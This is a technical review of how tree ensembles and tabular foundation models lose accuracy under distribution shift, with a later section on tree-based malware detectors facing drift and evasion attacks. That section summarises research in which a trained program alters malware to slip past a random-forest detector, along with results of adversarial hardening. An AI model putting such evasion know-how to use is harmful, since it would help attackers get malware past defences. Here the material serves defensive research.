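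Gardner and colleagues report that robust training can reduce the drop but also lowers accuracy before the shift. However, the methods that need several known training groups did not reduce the average drop on the nine tasks they ran on. They lost between 4.1 and 6.6 points on average, while the plain network lost 4.0 and CatBoost 3.5. Their reported averages seem to show a reduction because they leave out ASSISTments, where the other methods lost about 35 points. The group-based methods did not run on that task because its training data contain over 700 schools.

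### Groups that were already in the training data

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) studied a milder kind of shift in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*. In each of eight datasets, they used two attributes, such as race and sex, to define four groups. They trained each model on all four groups, then measured its accuracy on the group where it did worst and the accuracy gap between groups.

Worst-group accuracy limits the damage from a change in the mix of groups. If group g makes up a share $q_g$ of new cases and the model is right for a fraction $a_g$ of them, its overall accuracy is

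$$\sum_g q_g\,a_g\;\ge\;\min_g a_g .$$

For example, suppose a model classifies 90% of group A and 70% of group B correctly. If B makes up a tenth of the cases, overall accuracy is 88%. If B's share grows to half, overall accuracy falls to 80%. It cannot fall below 70% as long as the accuracy within each group stays the same.

The study tested more than 340,000 settings of 17 kinds of model, including random forests, three boosted-tree programs, robust networks and methods that aim for equal treatment of groups. The tree ensembles matched or beat the specialised methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) on both overall and worst-group accuracy. A specialised method had the highest worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither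 lead was statistically significant. Trees also needed less tuning and computation.

These results don't show any benefit from not extrapolating, because every group was present in the training data. More likely, boosted trees and forests did well because they were the most accurate models for such tables at the time. Most of the robust methods also need a smooth model trainable with gradients, so Gardner and colleagues applied them to ordinary neural networks, which tended to be weaker on tables. The comparison was therefore partly between trees and neural networks in general.

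### The networks that overtook boosted trees

Both studies predate the success of tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained once, mostly on artificial tables. A user gives the network a labelled table and new rows, and it predicts labels for the new rows without further training.

TabPFN-3 is the latest version of the best-known tabular foundation model. Its developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that it beat tuned combinations of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost in more than 80% of comparisons on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) also states that such models match or surpass specialised ones.

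Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3 on four large regression datasets, training on earlier data and testing on later data. TabPFN-3 had smaller errors than boosted trees tuned for eight hours. This is direct evidence about change over time, but it comes from the model's developer. The result compares accuracy after the shift, so it does not show which model lost less.

As a classifier, TabPFN-3 works much like a non-extrapolating predictor. Its last stage gives each training row a weight and returns the weighted average of the rows' labels. The weights come from a softmax, so they meet the conditions of the averaging formula. But the rest of the network determines these weights, and they can change outside the range of the training data, where a tree's outermost leaves keep its weights constant. The regression version does not use this stage, and Prior Labs trained the model partly on tasks that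 require extrapolation.

Biloš and colleagues found similar behaviour in two other models, TabPFNv2 and Mitra. A weighted vote over the training labels, with weights taken from a single late layer, came within about five percentage points of each model's accuracy. When the researchers made TabPFNv2's weights in that layer equal, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class. TabICLv2 instead behaves as if it compares each new row with the average of each class. Some of the networks that overtook trees therefore also classify by averaging training labels, so that property alone cannot distinguish trees from networks under shift.

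### How foundation models cope with a shift

*Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: home loans, blood lead and voting. It measured AUC, which, unlike accuracy, does not change just because one class becomes more common.

Performance generally fell after the shift, by between 0.003 and 0.060 depending on the kind of shift. The drop was largest for blood lead, where the held-out children differed in household poverty, and smallest for voting, where the held-out people lived in the American South. Models with a higher AUC before the shift tended to have a higher one after it. Loza and colleagues conclude that the best models lead after the shift because they performed better before it, not because they are more robust to shift.

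That conclusion fits the results for older models, but the study has weaknesses. It reports that every model got worse, yet its summary of the drops includes a few small improvements. It also compares models trained on real tables with models trained on artificial ones, and puts TabPFN-3 in the first group, although Prior Labs says it trained the model only on artificial tables. Two models produced no results for voting because they needed too much memory.

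Loza and colleagues ran no boosted trees, and their AUC figures cannot be compared with TableShift's accuracies, so their study doesn't show whether boosted trees would have lost more or less performance than the foundation models. As in TableShift, the held-out groups may include inputs outside the training range, but the researchers did not measure performance on those inputs separately.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) found a much wider range of outcomes for TabPFN and TabICL on 14 shifts, half in ordinary tables and half in images or text converted to numbers. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on one income dataset but fell by 15.6 points on heart disease data and by 83.5 points on Covertype, a vegetation dataset. A version of TabPFN trained on artificial data that drift over time was on average 1.4 points less accurate after the shifts.

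Their main aim was to warn users when a shift is harmful, without labels for the new cases. The method briefly retrains the last part of the network to classify a set of old labelled cases correctly while changing its original predictions for a batch of new cases. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict and the error on the old cases stays high. If the new cases differ, the network can meet both goals and the error falls. The method raises an alarm when the error is lower than in 95% of trials with batches known to be normal.

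With whichever of the two models worked better, the method detected at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts. With TabPFN alone, it detected only 19% of batches in one of those six, medical images from a different source. It also often raised an alarm when there was little or no harm. On bank-marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, it flagged at least 98% of batches. Nguyen and colleagues also used known shifted data, which a real user would not have, to choose one of the method's settings for each dataset. They list concept shift and pure label shift as out of scope. Label shift accounted for much of the lost accuracy in TableShift, so an alarm of this kind could miss losses that matter.

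### Regression with a gap in the data

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) offers a clearer test of how the shape of a model's predictions affects how much accuracy it loses. It compares LightGBM on regression tasks with an additive model, which sums smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs of features. The researchers removed a connected region from the interior of each dataset, trained the models on the rest and tested them inside the gap. A search program moved the region until a simpler model, usually nearest neighbours, failed there.

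A gap in the training data can hurt trees. If the points x = 4, 5 and 6 are missing from the y = 2x example, a fully grown tree puts a threshold at x = 5, midway between the remaining neighbours at x = 3 and x = 7. It predicts 6 at x = 4 and 14 at x = 6, although the correct values are 8 and 12. A straight line gets both right. The tree is wrong because it predicts in steps, not because its output is bounded, since the correct values lie well within the training range.

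The table gives median R² over the 22 datasets in the main comparison.

| Model | R² on ordinary test data | R² in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LightGBM | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The models were almost equally accurate before the shift, so initial accuracy cannot explain most of the difference in the gap. LightGBM lost more accuracy on 18 of the 22 datasets. Its extra loss in R² averaged 0.25, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median was 0.12. This suggests that smooth predictions can help when new inputs fall in a gap between training examples. The test doesn't cover inputs beyond the edge of the data, where there are examples on only one side to constrain a smooth curve. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, which did cover such inputs, tree-based methods had smaller errors than an ensemble of neural networks.

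The 22 datasets also leave out the additive model's worst failures. Dimitriadis and colleagues excluded every dataset on which both models had an R² of zero or less in the gap, because neither had learned anything useful there. On two of these, both about computer activity, the additive model's R² was about −111 and −232, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM. An R² of −232 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 standard deviations of the test targets, and −5.5 to about 2.5. If the main comparison had included either dataset, the average would have favoured LightGBM. Predictions that stay near the training targets would explain why LightGBM's errors were so much smaller.

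## How do tree-based malware detectors fare against time and against attackers?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or locking files for ransom. Attackers keep changing it to escape detection, so a detector faces distribution shift and adversarial inputs at the same time. Boosted trees are a standard tool for detecting malware.

### What a detector reads from a file

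A static detector examines a file without running it. Many researchers use the features of EMBER, a series of public datasets released since 2018. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version, which turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, counts of text patterns such as web addresses, details of its headers and digital signature, and warnings about errors in its format. A boosted-tree model then converts the numbers into a malware score.

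Harmless software changes too, as developers adopt new tools and new versions of the operating system. These changes can cause covariate shift, concept shift, a change in the share of malware, or all three. A tree classifies a new malicious file as malware only if the file falls in a leaf where most of the training files were malware.

### Testing in order of time

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) argue in *TESSERACT* that many published results for malware detectors are too high because researchers split their files into training and test sets at random. Suppose a family of related malware first appears in June, so a detector trained in March would have seen none of it. If the dataset contains 100 files from that family, tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, would train the detector on about 90 of them and test it on the other ten.

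Kan and colleagues measured the effect on Android apps with a linear model and a neural network. In cross-validation, the models had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught). When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, the models averaged 0.50 and 0.49. Neither model uses trees, but the leak comes from how the data are split, so it can inflate results for trees too.

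For Windows, Kan and colleagues trained boosted trees on EMBER files from the first three months of 2017 and tested them on the following 21 months. The monthly F1 score averaged 0.80. It dropped in January 2018, as recall fell markedly, and then settled at a lower level. But EMBER's creators had deliberately chosen harder malware for the 2018 data. Because the selection of files changed as well as their age, the drop does not show how fast boosted trees become outdated.

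When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in the model's training data from 25% to 50%, its average F1 score rose to 0.83. It caught more malware, but its precision fell. They also tested a random forest on PDF files from 2012. After training on four weeks of files, its F1 score averaged 0.97 over the next ten weeks. They suggest that its features may have been robust, or that ten weeks may have been too short for much to change.

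### Twelve weeks with EMBER2024

Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on 2.6 million files from 52 weeks in 2023 and 2024, then tested it on 606,000 files from the next 12 weeks. The files came in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless files, the detector caught 94.5% of the malware. Its AUC was 0.997, close to the maximum of 1. (One passage of the paper gives 0.995.)

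Joyce and colleagues also tried two harder groups of malware. The first was 2,709 test files from 75 families that were absent from the training data. The second was 6,315 files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first, but that at least five unrelated products detected a month or more later. They combined each group with the 303,000 harmless test files. The last column of the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the detector's precision across all levels of recall.

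| Malicious files in the test | Share of all files | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test files | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New families | 0.9% | not reported | 0.899 |
| Initially undetected files | 2.0% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

Precision falls when malware is rarer, even if the detector works as well as before. A detector that flags 1% of 303,000 harmless files raises 3,030 false alarms. If it also catches 94.5% of the malware, 99% of its alarms are correct in the ordinary test, but only 66% would be correct if there were only 6,315 malicious files. The fall from 0.997 to 0.572 therefore overstates how much harder the undetected files are.

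The undetected files are still clearly harder to classify. The AUC does not depend on the share of malware, and its gap from a perfect score grew about fifteenfold, from 0.003 to 0.046. The precision-recall area was also much lower for the undetected files than for the new families, even though malware was rarer in the test of new families.

Drift cannot explain most of this difficulty, because Joyce and colleagues collected the undetected files over all 64 weeks. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, count 4,868 undetected Windows files, of which only 605 first appeared after the training period. The way the files were selected is a more likely reason, since antivirus products also use machine learning and a file that gets past all of them is likely to look harmless to another model.

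### Why the two Windows results differ

The EMBER2024 test covers only twelve weeks, which is too short to contradict the earlier test. Kan and colleagues' model was twelve weeks past the end of its training period in June 2017, and its F1 score dropped about half a year after that. The EMBER2024 detector also used more features and had a training period four times as long. Either difference may have helped, but no experiment separates their effects.

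Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicate files only within each week, so a test file can closely resemble a training file from an earlier week. This overlap makes the test easier but is realistic, because malware authors often release slightly changed versions of old programs. Joyce and colleagues conclude that their detector handles such versions well and new families less well.

The two studies also use different measures. An F1 score depends on a fixed threshold, whereas the AUC depends only on how the detector ranks files. Suppose the scores of all malicious files fall from 0.9 to 0.4, while harmless files stay at 0.1. The AUC is still 1, but a detector with its threshold at 0.5 now catches none of the malicious files. Even the 94.5% figure assumes a threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms on the test files, and a user could not know that threshold in advance.

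### When did a file first appear?

A time-ordered test requires a date for every file. Windows programs contain a compilation date, but Raff and Kapoor found that it is often unreliable, about as often in harmless files as in malicious ones. They trained XGBoost on the EMBER2024 features, and a neural network on the raw bytes, to estimate when a file was first seen. The estimates were off by roughly a substantial part of the collection period, and no model put the files in a useful order. Researchers therefore still need outside records, such as the date someone first submitted a file to a scanning service.

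The trees did poorly partly because of the training range. All the test files first appeared after the training period, so every correct date was later than any date in the training data. A forest could at best predict the last training date, which would be about six weeks too early on average. Boosted trees can in principle predict beyond the training range, but they never did in Islam and Mohammed's simulations of business forecasts. The neural network was not limited to the training range and did not produce useful dates either, so this limit cannot be the only cause.

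The compilation date is also one of the features an EMBER malware detector uses. A tree treats all dates after its last date threshold alike, whereas a linear detector would keep raising or lowering the score as the date got later, whether or not newer files were more dangerous.

### A random forest for Android apps

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest recent test, which compared seven Android malware detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. About 10% of the apps were malicious. Only one detector is tree-based, a random forest with 101 trees. Two are linear models and four are neural networks.

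In the first month of testing, the forest had an F1 score of 0.833, the highest of the seven detectors. Over three years it averaged 0.235, the lowest, although four others were within 0.03 of it. A neural network had the best average, 0.360.

The forest's constant predictions beyond the training range could not help here, because its main set of inputs was 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for a certain permission. These features cannot leave their training range. New apps combine them differently or use functions that none of them record.

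The decline was much steeper than in the Windows test. Kan and colleagues likewise found less drift in Windows files than in Android apps, and attribute this to the slower development of Windows. The labels also differ. The EMBER files in Kan and colleagues' test counted as malicious if at least 40 antivirus products flagged them, whereas McFadden and colleagues required only two, though they repeated part of their work with a minimum of four. With a minimum of two, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 36% of other malware from that year and 87% of malware from 2023. With a minimum of four, they missed 16% and 66%. Stricter labels therefore reduced the errors but did not stop the decline. These averages cover all seven detectors, so they do not show how the forest alone would respond.

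### Attacks on the forest

McFadden and colleagues then trained a program to alter malware so that it escaped detection but still worked. They tested it on malware that all seven detectors had caught. The program could submit altered versions of each app up to 20 times and received only the forest's verdict. They had trained it against a similar forest built from different apps. It got 93.3% of the malware past the forest, while a version that picked its changes at random got 70.7% past.

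They hardened the detectors with 15 rounds of adversarial training, once using their own attack and once using an older one, then tested each hardened forest against both attacks.

| Attack used for hardening | Success of the new attack | Success of the older attack |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Older attack | 77.4% | 7.8% |

These attackers had full access to the hardened forest, including its scores, while the earlier success rate of 93.3% came from an attacker who saw only verdicts. A less informed attacker therefore cannot be the reason for the fall from 93.3% to 1.9%. The size of the fall is uncertain, however, because the two tests also used different features and periods.

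Hardening the forest against the older attack left it vulnerable to the new one. McFadden and colleagues explain that the older attack reuses a small set of changes, so the forest learns from less varied examples.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, adversarial training had barely made forests more robust. One possible reason for the difference is that McFadden and colleagues' attackers had to choose from a fixed list of changes, and the defender trained against the same list. When the defender trained against only half the list, the new attack succeeded in 8.7% of cases if the attacker was limited to that half, and in 91.3% if the attacker could use the full list. Both figures are averages over the seven detectors. For the second average to be that high, the attack must have succeeded against the forest at least 39% of the time, even if it always succeeded against the other six.

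### Updating and hardening solve different problems

Hardening lowered the forest's F1 score in the first month slightly, from 0.833 to 0.818, and raised its three-year average from 0.235 to 0.318, which is still poor. The usual remedy for drift is to update the model. McFadden and colleagues did this every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detector was uncertain about them. The next table gives averages over all seven detectors and three years, for attackers with full access.

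| Treatment | F1 score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.498 | 98.2% |
| Hardening | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| Hardening, then monthly updates | 0.479 | 19.4% |
| Hardening, then updates that include new evasions | 0.490 | 0.6% |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that adapting to drift and resisting attackers are "largely orthogonal", meaning that progress on one brings little progress on the other. They do not report the forest's results separately in this comparison. However, after monthly updates the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time on average across the detectors, so it must have succeeded against the forest at least 87% of the time. Updating therefore did little to protect the forest, and the forest's F1 scores show that hardening did little against drift.

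The two remedies add different information to the training data. Updates add recent apps, few of which were built to evade this detector. Hardening adds altered copies of old malware, which contain little information about new families. The last treatment adds both. Attacks against it succeeded 0.6% of the time, but this figure probably understates its vulnerability, because the attackers in this comparison learned their strategy once and never adapted to the updated detectors. When McFadden and colleagues trained new attackers against the hardened models, the average success rate was 9.9% rather than 0.1%.

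### Trees as one layer of a larger detector

Commercial antivirus products usually combine several methods, so malware that evades the tree model may still be detected. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an open imitation of such a product in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). The first layer looks for patterns from known malware, the second is an XGBoost model with EMBER features, and the third is a neural network that analyses what a program does when it runs in an emulator.

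Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more effectively. Ponte and colleagues also tried to save computation by training the later layers only on files that the earlier layers had not settled. This made detection only slightly worse, but it also made the system less robust. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the trees contributed.

To save time, the system accepts XGBoost's classification when the model's confidence is very high and sends only the remaining files to the third layer. A malicious file that XGBoost scores as almost certainly harmless therefore never reaches the neural network in that layer. Trees make this a particular risk because their confidence does not fall as an input moves away from the training data. Sending more files to the third layer would reduce the risk, but analysing a program's behaviour takes several seconds per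 file, while the trees take a fraction of a second.
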